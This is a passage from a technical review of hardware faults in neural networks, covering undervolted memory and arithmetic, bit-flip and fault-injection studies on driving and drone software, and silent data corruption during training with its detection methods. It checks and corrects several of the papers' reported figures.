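| 8-bit, clipping | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| 8-bit, trained with 1% errors | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
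| 4-bit, clipping | 94.7% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 84.2% |
| 4-bit, trained with 1% errors | 94.6% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 90.2% |

Clipping accounts for most of the improvement. Training with errors adds only 1.5 points to the 8-bit network at an error rate of 1%, but 3.6 points at 1.5%. A more extreme test on handwritten digits used a network with 2-bit weights and an error rate of 12.5%. Clipping alone left that network at chance level, while adding training with errors gave 99.1% accuracy.

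Stutz and colleagues conclude that their methods save about 20% of the energy while losing less than 1 percentage point of accuracy compared with a normal 8-bit network, and 30% while losing less than 2.5 points, "even for 4-bit DNNs". The 4-bit network in the table loses 4 points at the 1% error rate that corresponds to a 30% saving, so the smaller loss must come from a differently tuned network. The savings apply only to memory accesses, not to the whole accelerator.

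### Why the robustness carried over to other chips

Earlier researchers had trained networks for the errors of one chip. *MATIC* (2017), for example, describes an accelerator whose networks learn to work around the measured faults in its memory. Stutz and colleagues imitated this approach by training a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% bit errors. The network's accuracy was 92.1% with this pattern but fell to 85.9% at a 1% error rate, which corresponds to a higher voltage, even though all the remaining flips had been present in training.

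This probably happened because the network had learned weights that were right only after the flips. When some of the flips disappeared, those weights took on values that the network had never used. The network did even worse on new patterns. A version with clipping reached only 38.4% on random patterns at 2.5%.

Training with random bit errors changes the error pattern in every step, so the network doesn't become dependent on particular bits being wrong. Each step also uses the correct weights, which prepares the network for higher voltages. Stutz and colleagues tested one such network with error patterns measured on two chips, neither of which was used in training. On the chip with scattered errors, accuracy was 93.0% at an error rate of 0.86% and 90.6% at 2.75%. On the chip with errors in columns, accuracy was 94.0% at 0.14% and 91.0% at 1.08%. Column errors are harder to tolerate because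 they can affect the top bits of many weights at once. Two chips are a small sample, but the second chip's errors differ clearly from the random errors used in training.

### EDEN: matching data to unreliable main memory

*EDEN* (Koppula, Orosa et al., 2019) lowers the voltage of DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, and shortens the wait between opening a row of memory and reading it. The shorter wait saves time but causes further errors. EDEN measures a memory module's errors, retrains the network with them, and finds the error rate that each layer's weights and activations can tolerate. It then places the most tolerant data in the parts of the memory with the lowest voltage. ResNet101 could tolerate an error rate of 4% across the whole network, but 13% in the last layer's weights.

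The retraining raises the error rate gradually, because starting at the full rate sometimes made accuracy collapse. For floating-point networks, EDEN also replaces any value outside the expected range with 0 when the processor loads it. Even without retraining, this raised the tolerable bit error rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. Zeroing worked better than clipping to the nearest bound, and Geissler and colleagues later found the same for weight faults.

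With a permitted accuracy loss of 1%, the object detector YOLO tolerated an error rate of 5%, which allowed a voltage cut from 1.35 to 1.00 volts. SqueezeNet tolerated an error rate of only 0.5%, which allowed a cut of 0.10 volts. The YOLO figure comes from software injection and is surprisingly high for FP32, where an error rate of 5% leaves about 81% of weights with at least one wrong bit. Koppula and colleagues ran only one network, a small LeNet, on real low-voltage memory, and it kept its accuracy with a cut of about 0.25 volts.

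In simulations, EDEN saved between 21% and 37% of DRAM energy, depending on the processor. Koppula and colleagues cite estimates that DRAM uses 30% to 80% of the energy of systems with neural network accelerators. EDEN saved just over 30% of DRAM energy on the two accelerators they simulated, which would be about 10% to 25% of the whole system's energy. Shorter waits for DRAM also made CPUs 8% faster on average.

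EDEN depends on accurate measurements of the memory it will use. Retraining ResNet101 hardly helped when the error model fitted the memory module poorly. Measuring a 4-gigabyte module takes less than four minutes, but it has to be repeated as the memory ages or its temperature changes. Stutz and colleagues' method doesn't need these measurements, but it can't make use of differences between parts of the memory.

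### Where an undervolted chip fails

In *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020) lowered the voltage of real FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, until the chips stopped working. They tested three boards of the same type with five INT8 image classifiers.

The specified voltage was 850 millivolts. On average, accuracy stayed intact down to 570 millivolts, fell increasingly fast below that, and was no better than guessing at 540 millivolts, where the chips also stopped responding. Removing the 280-millivolt safety margin made the accelerator 2.6 times as power-efficient without accepting any errors. Lowering the voltage from 570 to 540 millivolts increased power efficiency by another 43%.

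Most of the benefit therefore came from removing the manufacturer's safety margin, not from the networks' tolerance of errors. The chip ran with errors over a range of only 30 millivolts, and the lowest safe voltage differed by 31 millivolts between boards. A voltage that causes a few errors on one board could cause none on another or crash it, so each board would need its own setting.

Slowing the clock from 333 to 200 megahertz prevented the accuracy loss even at 540 millivolts. At the slower clock speed, power efficiency was 25% higher than at 570 millivolts, rather than 43% higher, and the accelerator did 30% less work per second. Higher temperatures also reduced the errors, because they make these circuits switch faster when the voltage is low. Koppula and colleagues note that errors in DRAM instead increase with temperature.

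### ReaLM: accepting some errors in a language model's calculations

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to language models and to errors in arithmetic. They assumed that ECC protects the memory and injected random bit flips into the 32-bit results of INT8 matrix multiplications in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B.

The most sensitive multiplications were the last in each attention block and the last in each feed-forward block. Both feed into a normalization layer, where one huge value distorts all the others. In one example, a single error raised the standard deviation from 2.83 to 6.30. The model converts the results of several other multiplications back to INT8, which limits the size of any error. This may explain why Xie and colleagues found the value layers robust, while Sun and colleagues, who didn't use INT8, found them sensitive.

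Errors also did more damage while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating the answer. The model stores intermediate results for the prompt and reuses them for every new token, so an error in those results affects the whole answer.

Xie and colleagues then kept the total error constant and varied the number of wrong values. For example, a total of 2²⁴ can be one error of 2²⁴ or 16,384 errors of 1,024. The sensitive multiplications tolerated only many small errors. The robust ones tolerated many small errors or a few large ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely reduced accuracy. This is probably because medium-sized errors are already large enough to reach the INT8 limit, and there are more of them than large ones.

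ReaLM uses this result to decide which errors to correct. It starts from a *checksum*, a standard way to check a matrix multiplication Y = WX. The column sums of W, multiplied by X, must equal the column sums of Y:

```
     W          X          Y
   1   2      1   0      5   2
   3   4   ×  2   1  =  11   4

column sums of W:              4   6
the same, multiplied by X:    16   6
column sums of Y:             16   6
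```

If a flip changes the 11 to 75, the first column of Y adds up to 80 instead of 16, and the difference of 64 reveals the error. An ordinary checksum would then trigger a repeat of the calculation. ReaLM first adds up the differences of all columns to get the total error D, and calculates a size limit θ:

log₂ θ = b − (a − 1) × log₂ D

Here a and b are constants from the injection experiments, with a greater than 1, so the limit falls as the total error rises. ReaLM counts the columns whose difference exceeds the limit and repeats the multiplication at the normal voltage only if too many do. One weakness is that errors of opposite sign can cancel out in the sums.

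In a simulated array of 256 by 256 MAC units, the additional circuits increased area by 1.42% and power by 1.79%. For one of the robust multiplications in OPT-1.3B, the array could run at 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.90. Perplexity rose by 0.29, compared with 18.54 without protection, and energy use was 23% lower than with the best earlier method.

ReaLM's saving of up to 35.83% applies to only one type of multiplication. For the two sensitive types, the saving in OPT-1.3B was only about 3%. The feed-forward layers, where ReaLM saved 15% on one multiplication and 3% on the other, account for two-thirds of the computation in this model's linear layers. Weighted by computation, the average saving across the linear layers is about 14%, provided the chip can change its voltage from one multiplication to the next.

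### Timing errors in the logic

Random bit flips are a fairly good model of errors in low-voltage memory, but undervolting also slows the circuits that do arithmetic, so some signals arrive too late. Whether this happens depends on the numbers involved. For example, when an adder adds 1 to −1, which is all 1s in binary, a carry has to travel through every bit position. The highest bits settle last, so they are the most likely to be wrong, and errors in them change the result the most.

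Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, argue that the errors caused by low voltage are "not stochastic noise". They simulated an array of 32 by 32 MAC units with 24-bit accumulators, in a 2-nanometre process at 0.5 volts. Nearly all the errors were in the top seven bits when the simulation left out manufacturing differences between transistors, but they reached down to the 12th bit when it included realistic differences. A slow unit makes errors persistently, and one such unit reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 to 0%.

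Narrowing the weights from INT8 to INT4 did not make timing errors less frequent, because the accumulator is 24 bits wide in both cases. The robustness that Stutz and colleagues achieved can't be expected to carry over to timing errors either, because the limited range of INT8 protects stored weights but not the wider accumulators. Their results support undervolting only the memory, with the logic on a separate supply.

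The FPGA experiments show that timing errors are not always so destructive. When Salami and colleagues lowered the voltage of the logic but not of the main on-chip memory blocks, accuracy declined over a range of voltages before it collapsed, though the range was narrow. The objection applies less to ReaLM, because a checksum detects a wrong sum whatever its cause, and repeating the calculation at normal voltage removes a timing error. However, Xie and colleagues set ReaLM's limits using random flips, and a slow unit that keeps corrupting the same outputs could do more or less damage than random flips do.

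Maras and colleagues avoid the errors instead of accepting them. Their chip ignores the unreliable top bits of the accumulator, and they train the network so that its sums fit into the rest. With P reliable bits and N-bit inputs, a sum can't overflow if the integer weights w that contribute to it average zero and satisfy

Σ |wᵢ| ≤ (2ᴾ − 2) / (2ᴺ − 1)

At 1.8 gigahertz, 14 bits are reliable. The absolute values of the weights can then add up to at most 1,092 for 4-bit inputs, but only 64 for 8-bit inputs, so most of the weights in a large layer would have to be 0. Layers that can't meet the limit run at a lower clock speed, which makes more bits reliable. *GAVINA* (2025) describes another way to protect the high bits. Its accelerator processes numbers one bit position at a time and can use a lower voltage for the less important positions.

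On average over four networks, the method of Maras and colleagues used 39% less energy than running at the normal 0.7 volts and kept the accuracy loss within the limit they had set. Much of this saving comes from lowering the voltage to 0.5 volts. Compared with a chip that also runs at 0.5 volts but slowly enough to avoid all timing errors, it saved 18% to 20% for the two convolutional classifiers and 12% for the language model OPT-125M.

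## Searching for hazardous faults in self-driving software

A self-driving car can still drive safely after misreading one camera frame. The next frame arrives a fraction of a second later, usually without the error. Driving software also combines camera images with data from other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software tracks objects over time, so one failed detection doesn't remove a pedestrian from its model of the road. A controller then smooths the commands to the throttle, brakes and steering. If a wrong command still speeds the car up, the software can measure the higher speed and brake.

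In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) flipped bits in the results of a driving system's GPU instructions. Some flips made the system misclassify objects for up to eight frames in a row, or about a second, but none of these misclassifications changed a command to the car. Counting wrong labels would have recorded failures even though the car was never in danger, so the researchers measured safety violations instead.

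### A safety margin and 41 types of fault

The study's tool, DriveFI, defines safety as the difference between two distances:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the free distance to the nearest object in the car's path, and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop with the hardest braking that is still comfortable. The car is safe while the margin δ is positive both ahead and to the sides, where the lane edge counts as an object. DriveFI searches for faults that reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

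Jha and colleagues tested two systems designed to drive without human help. NVIDIA's DriveAV drove three freeway scenarios in the simulator DriveSim, and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 drove three urban scenarios in the open-source simulator CARLA. Each Apollo scenario has 2,400 scenes, one per camera frame.

DriveFI corrupts the variables that one part of the software passes to the next, such as the distance to an obstacle or the throttle command. Its main fault model has 41 fault types, each of which gives one variable a fixed wrong value in a single scene. For example, a fault can set the throttle to its maximum, double the measured speed, or make the software treat a pedestrian as a vehicle or as nothing at all. With 2,400 scenes, there are 98,400 possible faults per scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. The paper also gives a figure of 272 days, which doesn't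 match this calculation.

### Following one predicted fault

DriveFI selects which faults to simulate using a *Bayesian network*, a model of how each variable's probable value depends on other variables. Its links follow the flow of data through the driving software, from the detected objects to the planned commands, the smoothed commands and the car's motion, and from one time step to the next. Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to recordings of simulated drives. They included drives with random faults because normal driving doesn't produce all the abnormal values a fault can cause.

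In the main example, the car is travelling on a freeway at 33.5 metres per second, about 120 kilometres per hour. Another car moves into its lane, and the safety margin falls from 20 metres to 2. The candidate fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment.

DriveFI starts with the values recorded in the golden run. It sets the throttle to 0.6 in the network and cuts the links into that variable. Otherwise, the network would infer from the high throttle that the planner had detected a clear road. Variables that don't depend on the throttle keep their recorded values. The network then estimates the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next time step, and equations of motion give the stopping distance.

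This example calculation assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared and a speed increase of 0.4 metres per second, neither of which comes from the paper. On a straight road, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate.

```
             speed       stopping distance   free distance   margin
golden run   33.5 m/s    93.5 m              95.5 m           2.0 m
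with fault   33.9 m/s    95.8 m              95.5 m          -0.3 m
```

The margin is now negative, so DriveFI adds the fault to its list. It injects the fault in the simulator only after listing it, and the car in the example crashes.

### 561 predictions and 460 hazards

The reported search covered only the three Apollo scenarios. Together they have 295,200 possible faults, of which DriveFI selected 561. In the simulator, 460 of these (82%) led to a hazard.

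| Method | Driving system | Faults simulated | Hazards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random GPU bit flips | DriveAV | 2,400 | 0 | about 8 days |
| DriveFI's selection | Apollo | 561 | 460 | 4 hours to select, 54 hours to simulate |
| Every fault on the list | Apollo | none (estimate only) | unknown | about 5 years |

The simulator runs used a different criterion from the predictions. A run counted as a hazard if the car came within 1 metre of an object ahead or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane. Jha and colleagues describe 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian. But the median closest distance in the selected runs was 0.32 metres, so many of these accidents may have been near misses.

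The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. The scenario with no traffic in the car's own lane had none. In the other two scenarios, the critical moments included the first detection of a pedestrian, the start of braking, and turns with no vehicle ahead to follow. Of the faults DriveFI selected, 24% were in the throttle command and 15% were in an obstacle's class after sensor fusion. None were in the class assigned by the camera alone, presumably because the other sensors would have compensated.

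The paper claims that DriveFI is 3,690 times as fast as exhaustive testing, based on 615 days for exhaustive testing and 4 hours for DriveFI. But the 615 days are for one scenario, while the 4 hours cover three scenarios and leave out the 54 hours of simulation. Correcting for both lowers the factor to about 760. DriveFI also needs 20 to 50 training runs for each fault. If "each fault" means each of the 41 fault types, training adds at least five days and lowers the factor to about 250.

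Jha and colleagues also report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards, although faults that lasted for many scenes did cause hazards in a few runs. A random draw from Apollo's fault list would pick one of the 460 confirmed hazards about once in 640 tries, or once every four days of simulation. Only some of the 5,000 runs were draws of this kind, so the lack of hazards isn't surprising. DriveFI still has a very large advantage over random search.

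It is unclear how many hazardous faults DriveFI missed. The study checked the faults the network selected but didn't run all the others. A linear model that predicts one step ahead could easily miss a fault whose effect builds up slowly.

### Corrupted variables and flipped bits

The bit flips and the selected faults can't be compared directly, because they affected different driving systems and parts of the software. Jha and colleagues couldn't inject GPU faults into Apollo because of incompatible driver versions. In DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen instruction. The software crashed or hung in 7.35% of the runs, and about 1.9% of the flips changed a command to the car. No flip caused a hazard, so the hazard rate is at most about 0.13% of flips, at 95% confidence. Jha and colleagues also report that 0.02% of the injections led to misclassifications.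 That would be less than one run, so the figure probably refers to camera frames.

DriveFI's search shows which wrong values are dangerous and when, but not how often a bit flip produces them. If the throttle command of 0.2 is an FP32 number, no single flip changes it to 0.6. Only three of the 32 possible flips raise it by more than a fifth, to 0.4, 0.8 or 6.8 × 10³⁷, and a simple range check would catch the last. A flip would also have to occur during one of the few critical scenes to be dangerous. To calculate a failure rate they could compare with the limit of 10 FIT, engineers would need the probability of each corruption, which the study doesn't estimate.

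Jha and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by using DriveFI to find the critical scenes and then injecting random hardware faults only in those scenes. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that could support such experiments. The bench uses LLFI and NVBitFI to flip register bits in the CPU and GPU while the driving software controls a simulated car.

### One flipped register bit in a drone

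In *Silent Data Corruption in Robot Operating System*, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues (2023) injected bit flips into the software of a simulated drone. Separate programs map obstacles, plan a path and control the flight, all on a CPU. The injector pauses the programs at a random moment, finds a register that one program's current instruction uses, flips one bit in it and lets the programs continue. They assumed that ECC protects the memory.

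Hsiao and colleagues first tested the programs in isolation, with 5,000 injections each. OctoMap, which builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space, was the most likely to produce a wrong result. In complete flights with one bit flip each, however, faults in OctoMap had almost no effect. If one occupied cell wrongly appears free, the cells around it still mark the obstacle. Faults in planning and control did more damage, so anyone relying only on the isolated tests would have protected the wrong program. These faults made flights up to 57.3% longer and reduced the success rate by up to 8%.

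With only 100 flights for each program, a difference of 8 percentage points is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. A larger test ran 300 flights with injected faults in each of four environments. In the environment with the densest obstacles, the success rate was 9.7 percentage points lower than without faults.

Single bit flips may have done more harm here than in DriveAV because a drone can keep following a wrong waypoint until it replans its route, whereas the car recalculates its throttle several times a second.

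Hsiao and colleagues also built a detector that monitors the values passed between the programs. It checks only the sign and exponent bits, because flips in the mantissa made little difference to the flights. A small neural network learns how these values normally change from one moment to the next. If a change looks abnormal, the software repeats the control step, which takes 0.46 milliseconds. In the best case, this restored the success rate to its fault-free level. It added at most 0.0062% to the computing time.

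### Flipped weights in driving networks

A flipped weight in memory stays wrong until the software reloads it, so later frames can't correct it. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested this fault in CARLA on two systems. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research system that drives by itself, and OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system that supports more than 250 car models. Before each drive, they flipped two bits in one FP32 weight. They chose the weight either at random or from the 50 with the highest values of (gradient × weight)², an estimate of how much the network's accuracy depends on a weight.

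In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful flips in OpenPilot. They ranked the weights in the same way and tried flips in the upper 16 bits of the top 100. They kept the flip that changed the predicted path most in a chosen direction, then searched for a second one. During the drive, their software activated the flips at a dangerous moment, for example when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. They ran 400 one-minute simulations covering four traffic scenarios and five types of unwanted movement.

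The table shows the share of drives with each outcome.

| System | Flipped bits | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC | two in a random weight | no car ahead | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| LBC | two in a top-50 weight | no car ahead | 14% | 14% |
| OpenPilot | two in a random weight | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| OpenPilot | two in a top-50 weight | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% |
| OpenPilot | two chosen by search and timed | 42.3% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

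LBC's accident rate of 5.9% is close to 6.25%, the chance that two random bits of an FP32 weight include the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit probably caused most of the accidents, as it caused most of the damage in image classifiers. LBC has no safety checks, and every hazard ended in an accident. Ranger, which clips abnormal activations, helped LBC in every scenario and type of weather that Schmedding and colleagues tested. The improvement was significant in cloudy weather, the condition in which they had recorded Ranger's bounds.

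OpenPilot had few accidents with random flips because it returns control to the driver when it detects a problem. It did so in 21.4% of the drives with random faults and in none of the fault-free drives.

The much higher rates that Zhao and colleagues report describe a worst case, because the flips were chosen deliberately. The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. With the same search but a random activation time, 80.5% of the drives still ended in an accident. However, that time always fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was already moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead.

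Their headline claim of 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative method is less informative. The figure comes from adding the two hazard rates for each method, which gives 118.25% for the search and 4% for the alternative. The alternative methods also flipped only sign bits, while the search could choose the more harmful exponent bits. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about ordinary random flips.

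Both studies of weights use double flips because ECC can't repair them. ECC does detect them, though, so a car with ECC memory could stop using the network or reload it. The results therefore apply mainly to memory without ECC, or to systems that keep running after an uncorrectable error.

Zhao and colleagues found that a newer version of OpenPilot, with a redesigned network and shorter FP16 weights, was still vulnerable. In two scenarios, chosen flips caused a collision with the vehicle ahead in 27.5% of the drives. A driver may not have time to prevent such accidents. In the older version, flips chosen to steer the car left led to a hazard after an average of 2.2 seconds, and flips chosen to steer it right did so after 1.3 seconds.

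## One-off faults during training

Unlike the driving software, a training program changes the network's weights at every step, so it can gradually undo an error. But each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a one-off miscalculation that would spoil one answer in a trained network can affect thousands of later training steps.

### Where an error goes in one training step

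A training step has three parts. In the *forward pass*, the network processes a batch of examples, and the program calculates the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. In the *backward pass*, the program works back from the loss through the layers to find the gradients. The *optimizer* then uses them to update the weights. For a single product y = w × x, the backward pass calculates two gradients:

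gradient of w = x × (gradient of y)

gradient of x = w × (gradient of y)

The optimizer uses the first to change the weight. The second is an activation gradient, which the program passes back to the previous layer.

A flip in an activation during the forward pass can change the loss and therefore the gradients in every layer. A flip in an activation gradient comes too late to change the loss of that step, but it corrupts weight gradients in its own layer or earlier ones. A flip in a weight gradient affects a single weight.

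The optimizer also has a memory. *Adam*, a widely used one, keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient g and v for its square:

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

change in weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget. (Adam also applies a correction that matters only early in training.)

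| Corrupted number | Gone after the step | Still there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | the activation and the wrong loss | changes to weights and Adam's averages, possibly in every layer |
| Activation gradient | the gradient | changes to weights and averages in the same or earlier layers |
| Weight gradient | the gradient | a change to one weight and its two averages |
| m or v | nothing | the wrong average, which fades slowly, and a change to one weight |

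When several devices train copies of the network, they average their weight gradients after each step, so a fault on one device affects all the copies. Averaging over eight devices divides the error by eight, but a gradient that was a billion times too large still leaves the average far too large.

### One corrupted gradient in Adam

Suppose a weight's gradient has stayed at 0.01, so m and √v are both 0.01. With η = 0.001, each step changes the weight by 0.001. Then a fault raises the gradient to 10,000 for one step. The table uses the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999.

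| Time | m | √v | Change in weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Faulty step | 1,000 | 316 | 0.0032 |
| 10 steps later | 349 | 315 | 0.0011 |
| 100 steps later | 0.037 | 301 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 steps later | 0.01 | 192 | 0.00000005 |
| 10,000 steps later | 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.000005 |
| 20,000 steps later | 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.0006 |

The gradient was a million times too large, but the weight moved only about three times as far as usual, because the error was in both m and √v and mostly cancelled out at first. The error fades from m much faster than from v, so the weight drifts for a few dozen steps and then almost stops changing. It takes about 20,000 steps to get back to half its normal speed, or about 460 with β₂ = 0.95, a common choice for language models.

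*Gradient clipping* shortens the recovery. If the combined size of the gradients exceeds a limit, the program scales them all down. With a limit of 1, the faulty gradient enters Adam as 1 instead of 10,000, and the affected weight's updates are back to half their normal size after about 1,200 steps. The other weights lose most of what they would have learned in the step with the fault.

A fault in one of Adam's two stored averages isn't offset by the other. If a flip raises m, the average gradient, to 1,000, the next step changes the weight by about 90 instead of 0.001. If a flip reduces v, the average squared gradient, to almost zero, the next change is about 32 times the normal size.

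Plain *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) keeps no such averages and subtracts η × g from the weight. The faulty gradient would move the weight by 10, and it would take a million steps with normal gradients of 0.01 to move it back.

### 2.9 million faults in a simulated training chip

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (Yi He, 2023) describes more than 2.9 million training runs with one fault each. The study also appeared at ISCA, a computer architecture conference. Each fault flips a single flip-flop once in NVDLA, which the researchers adapted for training in BF16 and FP32. The fault models build on FIdelity, which counts every active fault in a global control signal as a failure. Because training can recover from many wrong outputs, the researchers had to work out the effects of these control faults.

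Tracing 7,531 control variables revealed ten patterns of error. Some faults give 16 outputs random values or set them to 0, while others make the chip read or write at the wrong memory addresses. The patterns matched the RTL simulation in all of the roughly 11,000 test injections that had an effect.

The researchers then trained ten network configurations on eight devices each in Google's cloud. Seven were image classifiers, and the others were an object detector, a maze-solving network and a translation model. The researchers continued the runs for up to twice the normal number of steps to see whether a damaged network recovered.

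Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the runs ended with about the normal accuracy. The other 9.7% to 17.7% failed. Some almost immediately produced infinities or NaNs, which are easy to detect. Others lost accuracy for thousands of steps without any error message.

These percentages were probably calculated from a total that leaves out some flips, such as those in inactive circuits, so they are probably not failure rates per random flip. Two groups of flip-flops, which hold the top two exponent bits and certain control signals, make up 15.3% of all flip-flops but caused at least 87.6% of the failures. In the most sensitive network, those failures would be 15.5% of all runs, although only 15.3% of random flips would hit the two groups.

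### What a delayed failure requires

In every delayed failure, an abnormally large number appeared within two steps of the fault, either in the optimizer's running averages or in the *moving variance* of a batch normalization layer. The moving variance is a running average of how widely the layer's inputs vary. The network uses it in tests and after training, but not during training steps.

| What happens to accuracy | Fault and network | Where the large number appears | Observed size |
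|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly for 10 to 100 steps, then stays low | backward pass, optimizer like Adam | optimizer's averages | 3.6 × 10⁹ to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| Drops at once, then falls further | forward pass, optimizer like Adam, no normalization | optimizer's averages | 2.7 × 10⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Drops at once and stays low | optimizer like SGD | moving variance | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 1.2 × 10³⁸ |
| Normal in training, low in tests | forward pass, slow moving variance | moving variance | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ to 7.1 × 10³⁷ |

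The slow decline in the first row fits the Adam example, in which the weight drifts for a few dozen steps and then almost stops learning. Engineers later found this failure in real data centres and traced it to faulty hardware.

The failure in the last row occurred only in a network whose moving variance kept 99% of its old value at each step, instead of the usual 90%. At 90%, a variance of 10³⁰ falls to 1 in about 660 steps, but at 99% it takes about 6,900, which is longer than this network's normal training run of 1,960 steps.

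A large value in one of these places doesn't always cause a failure. If only a few values are wrong, training often recovers. Normalization layers also help by shrinking large errors in the forward pass, but their moving variance can preserve an error.

The loss is an unreliable warning sign. It jumped when a forward-pass fault caused a sudden drop in accuracy, but He reports that it looked normal throughout training after harmful faults in the backward pass. A normal loss throughout training is hard to reconcile with the falling training accuracy in the first row. More likely, the loss didn't jump when the fault occurred.

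### Checking the averages and repeating two steps

Since the large numbers appear so soon, the researchers propose checking the optimizer's averages and the moving variance at each step. For Adam, the limit is

20 × √n / B

where n is the number of products that add up to one gradient and B is the batch size. Under the method's assumptions, √n / B is the largest standard deviation a gradient should have, so a correct value would almost never exceed 20 times that. The limits for the tested networks were between 21 and 85. The smallest value that led to a delayed failure was over three million times as large as the highest limit.

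The derivation assumes that gradients follow a normal distribution. But Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) point out in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* that gradients in language models have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce. The calculated chance of a false alarm, less than 3 in 10⁸⁹, is therefore not credible for these models. The method could still work with a higher limit, because the gap between ordinary and harmful values is wide.

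After an alarm, all devices repeat the last two steps with the same data and random seeds. The checks added 0.003% to 0.025% to the running time, while checksums on the matrix multiplications added 5% to 7%. A run with one repeat took 0.04% to 0.15% longer. Limiting activations, as Ranger does, would have caught only 33.7% of the delayed failures.

It is unclear how the method restores Adam's averages. The program recovers the earlier weights by subtracting the last update from the current weights. Subtraction can't restore an average that a huge error has overwritten, because rounding has erased the original value. The program would need a saved copy, but the only stored items listed in the description of the method are the limits and random seeds.

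### Language models

In *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads in HPC Systems* (2025), Yu, Gu and colleagues injected one-off faults into the forward pass, gradients and optimizer states of language models. Tyagi and colleagues report that the campaign took more than 300,000 runs and 5,000 hours of computing. That is roughly one minute per run, which is probably too short to reveal many delayed failures. Yu and colleagues also developed LLMFT, a detector that learns to recognize faults from statistics of the training run.

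Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, distinguish temporary from lasting damage. They compare the loss of a faulty run with that of a fault-free run at each step, and record the largest difference and the final difference. To account for chance variation, they divide each by the largest corresponding difference between fault-free runs.

The first experiments used two models with 124 and 135 million weights. In 1% of the training steps, four bits were flipped in each of 100,000 numbers in the output of one component. In an attention layer, the model compares *queries* with *keys* to determine how much each token draws on the others, then mixes the tokens' *values* in those proportions. Faults in the values and the feed-forward layers raised the loss most at first, but the effect faded. Faults in the queries and keys raised it only a little, yet left some of the largest differences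 at the end. The model converts the comparison scores into proportions between 0 and 1, which limits the size of the error but can still direct attention to the wrong tokens.

In the backward pass, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the gradients. Small gradients have more 0s in the exponent, so more flips enlarge them. In BF16, for example, flipping the exponent bit worth 16 changes a gradient of 0.0000076 to 0.5. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the loss, and so every gradient, by 2¹⁵ (32,768), then divide the gradients by the same number before the update. The example gradient becomes 0.25, and the same flip now shrinks it. The top exponent bit remains vulnerable because it is still 0 in any scaled gradient below 2.

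Their protection method combines this scaling with two checks. The program calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It also checks whether activations grow unusually fast on one GPU compared with the others. If either check fails, the program repeats the step.

Tests of the method used Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, both trained from random weights. Each injection corrupted either 10 values (sparse faults) or 100,000 (dense faults).

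| Model and faults | Protection | Largest loss difference | Final loss difference | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sparse | none | 0.123 | 0.017 | +4.04 |
| Llama, sparse | TrainSDC | 0.0003 | −0.00004 | −0.003 |
| Llama, dense | none | training diverged | training diverged | – |
| Llama, dense | TrainSDC | 0.009 | 0.0006 | +0.17 |
| Qwen, sparse | none | 0.097 | 0.023 | +5.43 |
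| Qwen, sparse | TrainSDC | 0.0002 | 0.000004 | −0.001 |
| Qwen, dense | none | training diverged | training diverged | – |
| Qwen, dense | TrainSDC | 0.015 | 0.0006 | +0.18 |

The method added 1.65% to the running time for Llama and 6.76% for Qwen.

Each fault was transient, but there were 813 injections in a run of 814 steps, so nearly every step had a fault if they were spread evenly. The dense faults are also extreme. If the four flips in each value can hit any of its 16 bits, about 25,000 of the 100,000 values have a flipped top exponent bit, so it is not surprising that unprotected training diverged. The models were also at an early stage of training. Each run used only about 100 million tokens, and the changes in loss and perplexity imply a normal perplexity of about 230, which is very high.

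Gradient scaling provided most of the protection against sparse faults. On its own, it reduced Llama's final loss difference from 0.017 to 0.0003, while checking only the queries and keys left it at 0.017. With dense faults, no single part of the method was enough.

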